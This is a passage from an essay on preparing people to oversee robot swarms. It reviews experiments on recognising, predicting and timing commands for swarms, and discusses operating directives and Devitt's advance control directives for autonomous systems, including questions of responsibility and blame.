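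A chart of all the outcomes corrects people's impression of how often each one occurs, but it doesn't show what causes them. It can also lead people to apply the overall rate to the building in front of them. Suppose 3 per cent of runs fail, and every failure happens in the tenth of runs where the building is full of thick smoke. The failure rate is then 30 per cent in thick smoke and zero elsewhere, so an officer outside a smoke-filled warehouse who relies on the overall rate will underestimate the risk by a factor of ten. Splitting the chart by conditions that an officer can recognise on arrival helps prevent this mistake.

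What-if runs let people test their own ideas, such as sending twenty aircraft instead of thirty. But the robots' movements are partly random, so even two runs with identical settings differ. Someone who tries each number once will nearly always see one do better, and may think the number made the difference when it was only luck. The software could run each setting fifty times in the background and show the spread of results. Even then, the comparison is between simulated swarms, and Ligot and Birattari found that simulations correctly predicted which of two controllers would do better on real robots only about half of the time.

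### Recognising what a swarm is doing

All of these methods depend on people being able to tell what a swarm on a screen is doing. For the doctoral dissertation *Improving Operator Recognition and Prediction of Emergent Swarm Behaviors*, Walker (2017) tested this ability in 72 people recruited online, who watched 20-second videos of 2,048 simulated robots. Some of the robots moved at random, while the rest gathered at a point, flocked in a common direction or spread out.

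At first, half of the robots moved at random. After each right answer, this share rose halfway to 100 per cent, first to 75, then 87.5, then about 94. After a wrong answer, it fell halfway back to 50. On average, people could still recognise a behaviour when about 85 per cent of the robots were moving at random, which left about 300 robots performing it. A few of the right answers were presumably lucky guesses, so the true limit may be a little lower.

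Gathering was the easiest behaviour to recognise. Flocking robots need time to agree on a direction, and people who watched for longer before answering could recognise flocking even when more of the robots were moving randomly. Longer viewing made no clear difference for the other two behaviours. Several participants said they had unfocused their eyes to take in the whole crowd. Walker connects this with older research on motion perception, in which viewers could recognise someone walking from just 10 to 12 points of light on the person's body.

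The participants identified purely random movement significantly less often than any of the three behaviours, so some of them saw order in a swarm that had none. The comparison is slightly unfair, because the videos with a behaviour included easy ones in which half of the robots took part. But for an overseer, seeing order that isn't there may be worse than missing a pattern, since a swarm that has lost its coordination could still look as if it were searching. A set of runs for study should include some broken swarms, and the viewers should have to identify them.

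### Predicting where the swarm will end up

In Walker's next experiment, 26 people watched 256 robots for 30 seconds and drew on a touchscreen the outline that they expected to contain the swarm at the end. They could redraw it as often as they liked. Walker compared each drawing with the swarm's final outline:

accuracy = area inside both outlines ÷ area inside at least one of them

If the swarm ends up in a square 10 metres wide, and somebody draws a square of the right size but 3 metres too far to one side, the drawing scores 54 per cent. This is because the two squares overlap on 70 of the 130 square metres they cover together.

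| Behaviour | All predictions | Predictions made in the first 15 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Spreading out | 65.8% | 63.1% |
| Gathering | 43.1% | 34.4% |
| Flocking | 40.0% | 25.4% |

In the same example, a square of the right size but about 6 metres out of place scores 25 per cent. The robots started facing random directions, so at first little on the screen showed which way a flock would go.

Spreading out did best partly because of how the score works. As Walker points out, a small drawing error lowers the score more when the swarm covers a small area. If the swarm ends up in a 30-metre square, an error of 3 metres still scores 82 per cent. The three behaviours are therefore hard to compare, but the drop for early predictions of flocking and gathering is large and easy to believe.

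Participants in Walker's experiment predicted less than half a minute ahead, for a swarm with one behaviour in an empty two-dimensional space. An officer at a warehouse needs to foresee several minutes of a search among walls and smoke. But the officer may not need to predict the swarm's outline to the nearest metre. It could be enough to know that the aircraft tend to bunch up at the entrance. The experiment did not test this looser kind of prediction.

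### Choosing what to put on the screen

Walker also compared four displays. One showed every robot. Another showed only an ellipse around the swarm, a smaller ellipse around its middle half and a cross at its centre. The other two showed a small selection of robots, one with up to eight at the swarm's edge and the other with a varying number throughout it.

Predictions were about as accurate with the ellipses (51.2 per cent) as with every robot on view (50.5 per cent), although the ellipses need only 34 numbers per update and the full display needs 768. Accuracy fell to 45.5 per cent when the display showed only robots from the edge, and to 46.9 per cent when it showed some robots from throughout the swarm. A good summary can therefore replace the full picture for judging where a group will end up, but not for every question. For example, an ellipse around thirty search aircraft looks much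 the same whether or not there is an empty aisle in the middle.

In a third experiment, 21 people steered a flock of 256 robots past obstacles to a goal. The simulation paused from time to time, and they marked where the swarm was and which way it was heading. People who saw the ellipses reached the goal about as quickly as people who saw every robot, but judged the heading less accurately because ellipses do not show it. Those who saw only the robots at the swarm's edge took longest.

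More surprisingly, people who estimated the swarm's position and heading more accurately were hardly any faster. Their accuracy accounted for only about 5 per cent of the variation in the time taken. People can apparently steer a swarm well without being able to say exactly where it is, and the reverse may also be true. A quiz about the swarm's state would therefore be a weak test of whether someone is ready to run it.

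In Walker's last experiment, 22 participants guided 32 robots in a search for hidden targets. One group saw the robots, the map and a running total of targets. The other also saw lines between robots that could communicate, and a graph of the swarm's size and its discoveries over the past minute.

The extra information did not significantly increase the number of targets found, but it added to people's workload. In questionnaires afterwards, they reported trusting the swarm less than the other group did, and many said the additions were unnecessary or distracting. Walker describes performance as poorer in the concluding chapter, but the results do not support that. If anything, the group with more information explored slightly more ground. *Trade-offs of Dynamic Control Structure in Human-swarm Systems* (Kelly, Soorati and colleagues, 2024) cites a similar experiment in which more or even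 better information slowed operators down and did not necessarily help them complete tasks accurately.

Walker concludes that operators most need a few facts about the swarm as a whole, such as its size and how well the robots' headings agree. People in the last experiment seem to have watched for these already, because they reported less trust when headings varied more. Walker suggests displaying such facts over the swarm, for example as a cone that widens as the headings diverge, so that people do not have to look away from the robots. Looking away may matter less before deployment than during a mission, because a viewer can pause a recording to study a graph.

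### Learning when to wait

People also have to foresee the effects of their own commands. A command can work better if they wait before sending it, an effect called neglect benevolence.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Some robots are 2 metres apart and have orders to spread out to 10 metres. Every second, their spacing changes by a tenth of the remaining difference, so they move more and more slowly. The operator then decides that 6 metres would be better. The table shows how long after that decision the spacing settles to within 10 centimetres of 6 metres.

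| Operator sends the new command after | Spacing at that moment | Total time to settle at 6 metres |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | 2.0 metres | 35 seconds |
| 3 seconds | 4.2 metres | 31 seconds |
| 6 seconds | 5.7 metres | 15 seconds |
| 6.6 seconds | 6.0 metres | 7 seconds |
| 10 seconds | 7.2 metres | 34 seconds |
| 20 seconds | 9.0 metres | 52 seconds |

If the operator sends the command at once, the robots slow down as they approach 6 metres. If the operator waits, they reach 6 metres at speed on their way to 10, and the new command takes effect as they pass. Nagavalli, Luo and colleagues (2014), in *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Robotic Swarms*, formally defined the idea and proved that the effect exists for a class of linear systems, which seems to include this example. They also showed how to calculate the best time to send a command, and suggested that software could do this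 for operators, who are not good at estimating it.

Waiting between commands can also keep a swarm together. Walker, Nunnally and colleagues (2012), in *Investigating Neglect Benevolence and Communication Latency During Human-Swarm Interaction*, asked 21 people to search for 40 targets with 40 simulated robots. When the operator sent a new heading, each robot misread it by a different amount. The robots then corrected these errors by repeatedly averaging their headings with their neighbours'. Each new command brought the errors back, so sending many commands risked scattering the swarm. A scattered swarm was of little use because a target counted only if at least six robots detected it at the same time.

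In one version of the task, commands took 10 seconds to reach the robots, and the picture on the screen was 10 seconds old. With these delays, people sent about 18 commands instead of 28, and the swarm stayed better connected. Walker and colleagues take this as evidence of neglect benevolence. But people also found fewer targets, 16.7 on average instead of 19.9, so the delays hurt their performance more than the better connection helped it.

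In another version, with the same delay, the screen also showed a forecast of where each robot would be up to 20 seconds later. The forecast was a very simple simulation that extended each robot's course in a straight line. People found 18.9 targets on average, which was not significantly different from the result without any delay, but with 21 participants this does not prove that the forecast removed the whole effect of the delay. The result offers some support for the idea that people decide better when they can see a simulated future, though they saw the forecast while operating the swarm rather than beforehand.

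Nagavalli, Chien and colleagues (2015), in *Bounds of Neglect Benevolence in Input Timing for Human Interaction*, designed a task in which people redirect a swarm from one shape to another and their timing can be compared with the best possible. With practice, participants learned to approximate the best timing. Displays that showed the robots' progress towards agreement could improve their performance.

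However, people's commands still almost always came before the best moment, according to a summary of this research in *Human Interaction Through an Optimal Sequencer to Control Robotic Swarms*, by Li, Nam and colleagues. In the example above, waiting 3 seconds after the change of mind to send a command saves only 4 seconds compared with sending it immediately, while waiting 6 seconds saves 20. Written guidance to "wait for the swarm to settle" might not help much. A specific waiting time for each tactic, or a mark on the screen that shows when to act, would probably be more useful.

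### Planning the whole mission first

Li and colleagues' own experiment resembles Devitt's proposal more closely, because people had to settle everything before the swarm moved. Each of the 21 participants planned routes for ten simulated robots on 12 maps with obstacles. A plan was a list of behaviours, each with a duration, such as flocking east for a number of seconds and then gathering. When a participant ran the plan, the software drew the robots' paths on the map. The participant could then change the plan and try again, for up to four minutes per map.

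Li and colleagues describe the completion rate as poor, but give it as about a quarter in one sentence and about three-quarters in the next. The two figures add up to 100 per cent, so one is presumably the share of failures. Li and colleagues also conclude that planning a sequence in advance is harder than switching behaviours while the swarm moves, and suggest that it demands more working memory. That may well be right, but nobody in the experiment controlled the swarm live, so the experiment did not compare the two directly.

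Four minutes is also very little time. A fire service preparing its guidance could spend days on the same problem and keep only the plans that worked. The result is stronger evidence against having officers write a new plan when they arrive at a fire than against preparation in general.

Eleven participants could use an optimiser. They entered only the durations, and it searched for the best behaviours to fill them. With its help, people found their first successful plan in about 139 seconds instead of 158, a difference just short of statistical significance. Yet they used it for only about a quarter of their plans. Frequent users produced shorter routes, but they chose how much to use it, so they may have been better planners already.

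One likely reason for the low use is that the optimiser seemed to make obvious mistakes. If the durations were too short for the robots to reach the goal, it chose the plan that ended nearest to the goal in a straight line, even if there was an obstacle in between. Its designers intended this, but to the participants it appeared to have failed to account for the obstacle. A message such as "not enough time to reach the goal" might have prevented the misunderstanding. People preparing to oversee a swarm probably need similar explanations. They can see that an aircraft has turned back but not why, and they especially need the reason when a correct action looks like a fault.

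### Building the knowledge into the commands

An operator needs less foresight if some is built into the commands. Yadav, Jörg and Jain (2026), in *Mediating Human-Swarm Interactions Through a Robot Helper*, tested this with 24 people who herded 25 simulated animals in virtual reality. People couldn't command the animals directly, but the animals moved away from a robot helper that acted as a sheepdog. In one condition, people steered the helper with a joystick. In the other, they pressed buttons for commands such as "flank left" and "drive", and the helper worked out the movements.

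For "drive", the helper has to stay behind the flock as seen from the pen. It keeps recalculating where that is:

helper's position = centre of the flock − (radius of the flock + a safety distance) × direction to the pen

The direction is an arrow one unit long that points from the flock to the pen. If the flock has a radius of 8 metres and the safety distance is 3 metres, the helper aims for a spot 11 metres behind the flock's centre. A person with a joystick has to judge that position by eye repeatedly as the flock moves and changes shape.

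In 90-second trials, people got an average of 20 animals into the pen with the buttons and 10 with the joystick. They also rated the task as less demanding with the buttons, at 9.7 on a 21-point scale compared with 11.9 for the joystick. Yadav and colleagues had expected the buttons to help most with a loosely grouped flock, but their advantage in score did not depend significantly on how closely the flock held together.

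The participants had only a short practice session for each set of controls, so the buttons evidently spared them much of the learning. But the commands have weaknesses. One stray animal can shift the calculated centre of the flock and send the helper to the wrong place. Yadav and colleagues dealt with this by leaving groups of fewer than three out of the calculation, so the helper takes no account of where the stragglers are. An operator can use "drive" without knowing how flocks move, but still has to know that stragglers are a problem. For commands like these, it would be more useful to study simulations in which the command fails than the many in which it works.

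### Whether viewing beforehand improves later decisions

Most of these experiments measured how well people recognise, predict or steer a swarm that is moving in front of them. Devitt's proposal, however, depends on whether studying simulations helps people later make better decisions about a mission they have not seen. Walker, Li and Yadav each gave all participants in each experiment about the same amount of practice, so their results cannot show how much difference the practice made.

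The research on timing is more relevant, because people did improve as they worked with a simulated swarm. But they learned by giving commands and seeing the consequences, not by watching recordings, and they were tested on the kind of task they had practised. An officer will have to apply the learning to a different warehouse, perhaps months later.

A direct test would not be expensive. Forty officers would each have an hour to prepare, half by watching 60 simulated searches and half by reading the swarm's rules and limits. All of them would then receive the plans of 30 new buildings, decide for each one whether to send the swarm in, and write down what they expect to go wrong. The engineers would simulate the same 30 buildings to check the officers' answers. A third group could spend the hour on what-if runs, to find out whether trying things teaches more than watching. Repeating the test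 after a few months would show how much people had forgotten.

Until someone does this, it is reasonable to expect simulations to help people recognise a swarm's usual patterns and, if they can practise, time their commands better. An hour of viewing is less certain to help anyone decide whether the swarm is safe to use in a particular building. People in Walker's prediction experiment were poor at judging where a flock would be 15 to 30 seconds later, and the officer's decision may depend on details the recordings never showed, such as an open loading door.

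### Confidence after rehearsal

Preparation can also make people more confident without making them better at overseeing the swarm. An officer who watches 20 random runs and sees no failure may feel that the swarm is reliable, but by the arithmetic for clean runs, 20 successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to 14 per cent. Replays add to this overconfidence because viewers who know how a run ends can easily believe they would have predicted the outcome.

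Walker reviews research on two opposite mistakes people make with automation. They may rely on it so much that they stop monitoring it or accept its advice when it is wrong, or so little that they leave it switched off when it would have helped. The rehearsal should therefore bring people's confidence in line with what they and the swarm can do. It would be wrong to design it simply to make them more cautious, because a fire officer who keeps the swarm on the ground for no good reason may fail to find a survivor.

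People's trust in a swarm may not adjust by itself when the robots develop faults. In some trials of the experiment with hidden targets, Walker introduced five faults, each of which weakened the robots' tendency to align with each other. Neither people's trust in the swarm nor the number of targets they found changed significantly. Perhaps the faults were too mild to matter, in which case the participants were right to ignore them. The trials with faults also came after the one without, so practice may have hidden the faults' effect. But a rehearsal in which faults do no visible harm could teach people to disregard the same faults where they are dangerous.

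Asking people whether they feel ready is a poor safeguard. In Walker's steering experiment, participants did not perform worst with the display they ranked lowest, and their preferences did not correlate with their results. In Yadav and colleagues' study, 10 of the 24 participants preferred the joystick, although people penned half as many animals with it on average.

A better check is to stop each recording partway and have the viewers write down what will happen next and how sure they are. Forecasters have a simple way of scoring such answers, called the Brier score:

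score = average of (confidence − result)²

The score is the average squared difference between the officer's stated confidence and the result, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. Suppose an officer makes 20 predictions, is 90 per cent sure of each, and gets 13 right. The score is (13 × 0.01 + 7 × 0.81) ÷ 20 = 0.29. A colleague who got just as many right but claimed to be only 50 per cent sure each time would score 0.25. The confident officer's judgement is therefore less useful than that of a colleague who admits to not knowing, and both can see this from their scores. If the officer learns to say 65 per cent, the score improves to 0.23 with the same number of right answers.

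The recordings for this exercise should include unannounced faults, and the engineers should hold back some buildings so that the officers cannot remember the answers. Even then, the score measures how well an officer predicts the simulator, so someone with an excellent score may still be too confident at a real fire. Recordings of physical trials are scarcer, but including a few would reveal at least some of this error.

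## Written guidance for use, and responsibility for what follows

An officer who has studied sixty simulated searches may understand the swarm well, but the officer on duty next month may have seen none of them. Somebody therefore has to write down what the engineers and the first officer learned, in a form that people can follow at the scene. The document can also record who decides what, so that investigators know who is responsible for an accident.

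### From test results to instructions

Some of the guidance follows almost directly from the tests. Engineers can permit only the tactics they have tested and set the operating limits at the edge of the tested conditions. If the largest test run had thirty aircraft, the limit is thirty, even if a swarm of thirty-five seems likely to work.

Tests can also show that no guidance would be good enough. The cloakroom robots blocked the fire exit in both simulators and in the physical trials, so the only responsible instruction is not to use that version while the public is in the building.

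Conditions for stopping are harder to set, because a swarm that is about to fail can look much like one that is working. Suppose engineers want attendants to stop the cloakroom swarm before it jams, and the warning sign is a robot standing still outside the deposit area. The engineers compare three thresholds using 1,000 simulated runs, 20 of which ended in a jam. These figures are invented.

| Stop when a robot has stood still for | Jams prevented, out of 20 | Good runs interrupted, out of 980 | Share of stops that were necessary |
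|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 20 | 196 | 9% |
| 20 seconds | 19 | 49 | 28% |
| 30 seconds | 12 | 10 | 55% |

With the 10-second rule, about nine stops in ten are needless, and attendants may begin to ignore the rule. The 30-second rule misses eight jams. Twenty seconds seems reasonable for a cloakroom, where a needless stop wastes a minute, but a fire service might accept more missed jams because every needless recall delays the search for survivors. Engineers can calculate such a table, but the people who will use the swarm should decide which mistake is worse.

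The guidance must also define "stop". If the cloakroom robots in the physical trials had halted at a random moment, one would have been in front of the exit in more than a third of cases. Aircraft have to hover, land or fly home instead of halting, and thirty aircraft doing any of these at once need separate tests.

Finally, the guidance should lapse when the tests no longer describe the swarm, for example after someone installs a new program or rearranges the room. An expiry date helps with changes that nobody notices, such as wheels wearing down over a season.

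### A directive for the storage swarm

The directive below is an invented example. It assumes that engineers have added a radio beacon that keeps the robots away from the fire exit, and that the repaired swarm has passed its tests.

| Subject | Instruction | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Version | This directive covers program version 4, with the exit beacon. | The tests used this version. |
| Tactics | Attendants may start "store" and "closing time". Nobody may steer single robots. | Engineers have tested nothing else. |
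| Limits | Use at most five robots and three boxes, for 200 seconds at a time, with no guests in the room. | These were the conditions of the trials. |
| Before each start | Check that the beacon is on and that every robot obeys the stop button. | Without the beacon, robots block the exit. |
| When to stop | Stop if the fire alarm sounds, a person enters, the beacon fails, a robot or box is in the red zone, two robots are in the amber zone, or a robot stands still outside the deposit area for 20 seconds. Stop if anything happens that this page does not mention. | The first conditions protect people, and the last covers whatever the tests left out. |
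| After a stop | First clear both zones by hand. | Robots halt where they are. |
| Authority | The manager authorises each evening's use. Any member of staff may stop the robots. Only the manager may restart them. | A needless stop costs little. |
| Responsibility | The engineers answer for the program and its tests, the manager for the decision to use the swarm, and the attendant for the checks and stops. | Each answers for what they can influence. |
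| Records | Keep the robots' logs and a note of every stop for a year. | Engineers can replay what happened. |
| Expiry | This directive lapses after three months, if anyone changes the program, the robots or the room, or if a robot enters the red zone. | The tests may no longer apply. |

The last condition for expiry is strict, but it seems reasonable for keeping a fire exit clear. After one entry into the red zone, the engineers would have to look at the log before anyone used the swarm again. That entry would not prove that the tests were wrong, because even 3,000 clean runs are compatible with one failure in 1,000. At 30 runs an evening, that rate would put a robot in the red zone about once every 33 evenings.

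An attendant can follow this page without knowing the reasons for its instructions, but the manager needs to understand them because someone will eventually ask for a sixth robot on a busy night.

### Devitt's planning process

The cloakroom staff can press a button at any moment. Devitt's advance control directive addresses a harder case, a period in which people cannot intervene. Her less controversial examples include robots that enter tunnels to find trapped miners and autonomous defences against cyberattacks. She argues that if a use of autonomous weapons is justified, a directive should set out the justification and who is accountable, but she does not argue for any particular use.

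The commander prepares the directive with lawyers, decision scientists and experts in operations, technology and simulation. They work through scenarios at real-time, faster and slower speeds, a process Devitt calls advance control planning. She organises it using eight functions of command from the military historian Martin van Creveld, and separates what people do beforehand from what the system does later.

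| Function | People, before deployment | The system, during the mission |
|---|---|---|
| Collect information | Compile records of their own forces, the enemy, likely weather and terrain | Senses the actual situation and notes differences from the directive |
| Store and display it | Build a digital copy of the area and vary what users can see | Processes information on board |
| Assess the situation | Work through scenarios and set the parameters for decisions | Compares sensor readings with those scenarios |
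| Find ways to reach the objective | Compare alternatives and set the parameters for actions | Uses the prepared means, given their chance of success |
| Decide | Settle the options and what triggers each of them | Decides within those options, allowing for changes such as lost fuel |
| Plan | Set the sequence of actions | Carries out the sequence |
| Give orders | Send the orders and check that the system has received and interpreted them properly | Executes them within the parameters |
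| Monitor | Adjust the parameters after each simulation | Records its actions and reports when contact returns |

The table is written for one machine with one view of the world, and several rows are harder to apply to a swarm. Aircraft near the warehouse door may match their readings to the scenario "clear air" while those at the back match theirs to "thick smoke", so the two groups follow different parts of the directive. Checking that the orders have arrived also takes more work. If each of thirty aircraft has an independent 99 per cent chance of receiving an update, the chance that all of them receive it is 74 per cent.

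The finished document describes the machine and the terrain, weather and team it needs. It lists the types of mission it authorises, the legal rules that apply, the safety procedures, what to do with damaged machines and what the system must record. It separates the functions the manufacturer is responsible for from the behaviour the commander authorises. Devitt's list has no separate item for expiry, though she expects people to use what they learn from one operation to plan the directive for the next.

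The directive also states the commander's goals, values and attitude to risk. For instance, a small aircraft may be worth losing for a close look at an enemy, and a fire service would have to say how many aircraft it would be willing to lose to search the last aisle. Devitt adds that commanders must take responsibility for what a system fails to do. An autonomous vessel that passes a boat in distress, for example, can either help and reveal its position or stay hidden. Similarly, a search aircraft that finds a survivor can either stay there or carry on searching.

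Orders to people can leave much of this out because subordinates interpret them, but Devitt expects orders for machines to spell out many more options. She also mentions the battle of Goose Green in the Falklands War, where a detailed, phased plan nearly led to disaster for the British, and concludes that both commanders and autonomous systems need to be agile. A directive can make a system agile only by including branches that somebody thought of in advance, and every branch needs testing.

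She admits that the first directive for a weapons system may take a lot of work to write. Later ones could draw on a library of earlier documents, updated with new test results. This would save time, but people could easily sign text written for another swarm.

Devitt's national example is Australia, which published its system of control for autonomous weapons in 2019. It has five stages:

1. Law, policy and government direction constrain the design from the start.
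2. Engineers test the system, lawyers review it, and the people who will use it receive training.
3. The government and the military give strategic guidance, choose the weapons and decide the parameters of their operation.
4. The government approves the deployment, and the force trains and obtains certification for it.
5. Commanders decide to use the weapon under rules of engagement, targeting permissions and operating parameters.

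Any stage may come under review after the use of force, so the participants must record their decisions. Devitt suggests that a directive could bring these considerations together. She wants commanders to take part from the design stage, when they can still influence a system's limits and safeguards. A commander who joins only at the fifth stage can forbid the swarm to enter a street, but it is too late to add a sensor that recognises streets. Articles on Just Security, a site on law and security, similarly distinguish between designers who set parameters during development, commanders who authorise deployment and impose constraints, and operators who guide, observe and terminate systems in the field.

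### What the person who signs must bring

A signature makes somebody responsible, on Devitt's account, only if that person had autonomy, knowledge and capability when signing.

Autonomy means that the commander decided freely. Coercion, manipulation and automation bias, the habit of accepting what a machine recommends, all destroy it. The commander can still take advice or be persuaded, as long as their own reasoning settles the matter. Devitt also worries about decisions becoming a box-ticking exercise. For example, a cloakroom manager who signs ten minutes before a concert because the owner has already paid for the robots is not really deciding freely.

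Devitt borrows the medical idea of informed consent to describe the knowledge a commander needs. The commander needs experts who can explain the possible outcomes and how likely they are, and has to imagine future situations in enough detail to take responsibility for them. Someone who receives only the information that suits another person's agenda also cannot decide autonomously. If a supplier shows the fire service only the swarm's best sixty runs, much of the responsibility should stay with the supplier.

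Capability covers skills that commanders can practise. They must know how the machine works, exchange information with it, reason about complex hypothetical situations, follow chains of cause and effect between people and machines, and reason with probabilities. Commanders also need a suitable temperament. Devitt reviews the qualities that Clausewitz expected of a commander and finds that someone who plans in advance does not need courage in the face of danger. They still need the courage to accept responsibility, and patience with many hours of simulation.

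She leaves each country to decide how much training is enough, and says countries could benchmark commanders if suitable tests existed. The prediction exercise described earlier, in which officers say what a swarm will do next and how sure they are, might be one such test.

### The medical model

Devitt takes her idea from the advance care directive, in which people state what medical treatment they want if they later become unable to decide. These directives emerged in the 1970s to let patients near the end of life refuse treatments such as tube feeding or resuscitation. Someone makes a decision that others act on later, and the consequences may include death.

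Devitt acknowledges that the medical evidence is discouraging. She reports that the directives had some benefit for patients with dementia and for elderly patients in New York during the COVID-19 pandemic. But she cites Morrison (*Journal of Palliative Medicine*, 2020) for a wealth of evidence that they have no link with important outcomes. Clinical conditions change rapidly, and earlier conversations seldom go deep enough to cover the possible combinations of disease, prognosis and treatment. She tells anyone who wants to deploy autonomous systems in a confusing conflict to take this seriously.

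She replies that autonomous systems are not human beings. People can limit what a system does, perhaps to a few functions they can plan for acceptably, and the system will not change its mind about the agreement or depart from the authorised actions.

This solves part of the problem, because a machine will not change its decisions as patients do. But the difficulty Devitt describes comes largely from situations that turn out differently from what the patient imagined. In such a situation a machine may be worse than a doctor, because it will carry out an instruction that a doctor can see no longer makes sense, unless the directive specifies what to do when none of the scenarios fits.

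The reply is weaker still for swarms, because every robot can stay within its authorised actions while the group does something that nobody authorised.

Unlike a patient preparing a medical directive, a commander can rehearse the situation it covers by simulating the mission thousands of times before signing. Devitt notes that medical directives carry more legal weight after sustained conversations with experts than after a single talk. By the same standard, a commander who spent weeks with the simulations can more credibly claim to have known the risks than one who only watched a demonstration.

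Devitt also considers the objection that commanders, unlike patients, do not put themselves in danger. She answers that they risk legal responsibility and moral injury, the lasting harm people can suffer when they feel responsible for something terrible. Those risks may well make commanders careful, but they do not make a commander's directive equivalent to a patient's. A patient's signature has authority because the treatment concerns the patient's own body. A commander cannot consent on behalf of the civilians in a street, nor can a cloakroom manager for the guests. The medical precedent helps show how to prepare a directive, but the right to expose other people to risk must come from elsewhere, such as the law.

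### Aegis, Patriot and last-minute changes

Devitt's directive contains a particular commander's goals and risk preferences for particular types of mission. In Verbruggen's comparison of missile defences, it would therefore be closer to Aegis, which has a doctrine for each mission, than to Patriot, which has preset modes.

A commander who writes the doctrine shortly before the mission can allow for local conditions that no designer knew about, but there is little time to test it. Developers can test a preset mode for years in the form operators will use, whereas a doctrine written last week may combine limits in an untried way. For example, a manager who raises the limit to six robots for a busy evening adapts the directive to the event but goes outside the tested conditions.

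Simulation can narrow this gap when missions are short. At 100 times real speed, 3,000 runs of 200 seconds take an hour and forty minutes on one machine, so a manager who rewrites the directive after lunch can have the results before the doors open. The same number of half-hour searches takes 15 hours, which is too long for a fire officer at a burning warehouse. For emergencies, preset modes like Patriot's may be the only kind of guidance that has been tested enough.

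### Control before use and control in real time

People disagree, mostly in the debate on weapons, about whether limits set beforehand provide real human control. Wood (2026) argues in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems* (*Ethics and Information Technology*) that they can, even for "off-the-loop" systems, which nobody can guide or override after launch.

Wood's main example is a weapon that can tell tanks from cars but not from bulldozers. Its users can keep it away from building sites and farmland, or send it out at night when farmers are not working. They can also program it to switch off after an hour, choose which sensors must agree before it attacks, and load a list of markings that identify objects it must never strike. Each restriction rules out some outcomes, until those that remain are close to what the user intended.

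Wood uses Sean Welsh's distinction between the "policy loop", in which people define the rules, and the "firing loop", in which the weapon executes them. On this view, control depends on the policy loop. Wood objects to Human Rights Watch's demand that people control individual attacks as well as overall operations, saying that such a demand is a disguised ban and would rule out anti-missile systems that militaries have used for decades.

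The argument depends on users knowing the system well enough to reasonably foresee what it will do and to restrict it accordingly. Wood says that merely deploying it is not enough. The bulldozer example meets this condition because the weakness is known and a map shows where the bulldozers are likely to be. A swarm, however, may have weaknesses that appear only when many robots interact. *The more-than-human biopolitics of swarming* records the objection that interactions within a swarm, or between several swarms, make unpredictable events more likely.

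Wood would reply that unpredictability does not remove control. A soldier who throws a grenade controls it without knowing where each fragment will go, and someone who fires blindly into the air still controls the gun and uses it with gross negligence. But people know roughly how far fragments fly. If nobody knows roughly what thirty robots will do, Wood's own condition is not met. The argument therefore supports Devitt's proposal only when people have learned roughly what the robots will do from the simulations and the study of them.

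Even then, the users have to make the decisions themselves. Wood distinguishes systems that extend a person's will from those to which people hand it over, such as software that recommends targets to a tired analyst. This distinction also applies to writing a directive. If an optimiser picks the tactics and the commander signs the result without weighing it, the swarm may perfectly follow a policy that is not really the commander's.

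According to Devitt, the International Committee of the Red Cross requires effective human supervision, with timely intervention and deactivation, as well as limits set in advance. Supervisors can catch problems the planners missed, which no list of limits can do. The requirement is hard to meet for swarms because nobody can deactivate a swarm that has lost its radio link. Engineers could make every robot stop when it loses contact, but this would sacrifice one of the main advantages of a decentralised swarm.

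The other difficulty is that the cloakroom robots can travel at 2 metres a second. In the three seconds an attendant might take to notice a problem and press the button, a robot could travel 6 metres, and the room is less than 4 metres across. The button will therefore rarely prevent a robot from stopping in front of the exit, though it can shorten the time the robot stays there.

Asaro, whom Devitt quotes, says that the person who verifies targets and initiates lethal force must have time to deliberate, as well as training, information and accountability. No human can deliberate over each decision a swarm makes. If thirty aircraft each make one decision a second, they make 36,000 in twenty minutes, and thinking about each one for a minute would take 600 hours. Devitt's solution is for people to deliberate beforehand.

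This meets Asaro's requirement better for some attacks than for others. The commander can deliberate about a particular bridge, but if the directive permits attacks on any vehicle of a certain type, the commander has deliberated only about the type and has never seen the vehicle that the swarm destroys. "Verifying legitimate targets" seems to require more than that. A search for survivors doesn't raise this problem, because nobody has to judge whether each survivor should be found.

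*Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) distinguishes control by design, which relies on a weapon's reliability and predictability, from the power to terminate an engagement, which it treats as a last resort in an emergency. A swarm's overseers would benefit from having both wherever radio contact allows, and they should use the test results to decide how much to rely on each.

### Blame for what nobody could foresee

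A directive can also harm the person who signs it. In *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, a report on drone swarms in disaster response, Longo (2026) warns that blame tends to fall on the operator nearest to the system unless organisations assign responsibility explicitly. Researchers call such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact in a crash.

Longo also describes how a principle such as human control turns into checklists, logs and formal authorisations. These may help people to judge, or may only demonstrate control on paper. On a screen, human control can be reduced to a threshold that the operator has to confirm. The operator is then still formally responsible but has no practical chance to interrupt or disagree.

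Devitt shares much of this concern. She uses the term "cooked apples" for sane, well-meaning soldiers who lose their autonomy, awareness and capacity to act because the system has reduced their role. She holds that they are not responsible for the resulting decisions. By her conditions, a signature does not make someone morally responsible for an outcome they could not reasonably have foreseen. The danger is that an investigator, a court or a newspaper will treat the signature as proof that the person knew what would happen.

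Devitt considers whether a whole team should answer for an autonomous fleet, since a team prepares the directive. For comparison, she mentions legislation under consideration in Australia that would make the software company liable for a self-driving car's errors while the automated driver was engaged. She thinks war is different because states use force for political ends, and other states need to be able to trace that force to particular people. She therefore wants to protect the chain from machines to humans, with the senior commander perhaps accepting ultimate responsibility for each directive below.

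If the manufacturer is responsible for the robots' functions and the commander for what they authorise, no one is clearly responsible for how the swarm behaves as a group, which is where swarms cause the most trouble. Suppose the repaired cloakroom robots jam in front of the exit one evening, although every robot followed its program and the manager kept to every limit. The engineers can say that no robot malfunctioned, and the manager can say that the directive was followed. It would help to name in advance a person who answers for the group's behaviour. The most natural choice is whoever judged that the tests were sufficient, because that person at least had the chance to ask for more runs.

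Keeping compensation separate from blame would also help. The company that runs the cloakroom can pay for a guest's broken laptop whether or not anyone could have foreseen the accident. Blaming the manager should require showing that the manager ignored a limit, signed without the necessary knowledge or failed to stop the swarm when the directive required it. If the manager did none of these things, the useful response is to find out what the tests missed and let the directive lapse until someone fixes it.

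### The UN talks and US policy in 2026

Governments hold international talks on autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. They argue there about how much control has to happen before use and how much during it, though the talks do not cover civilian settings such as cloakrooms or fire services.

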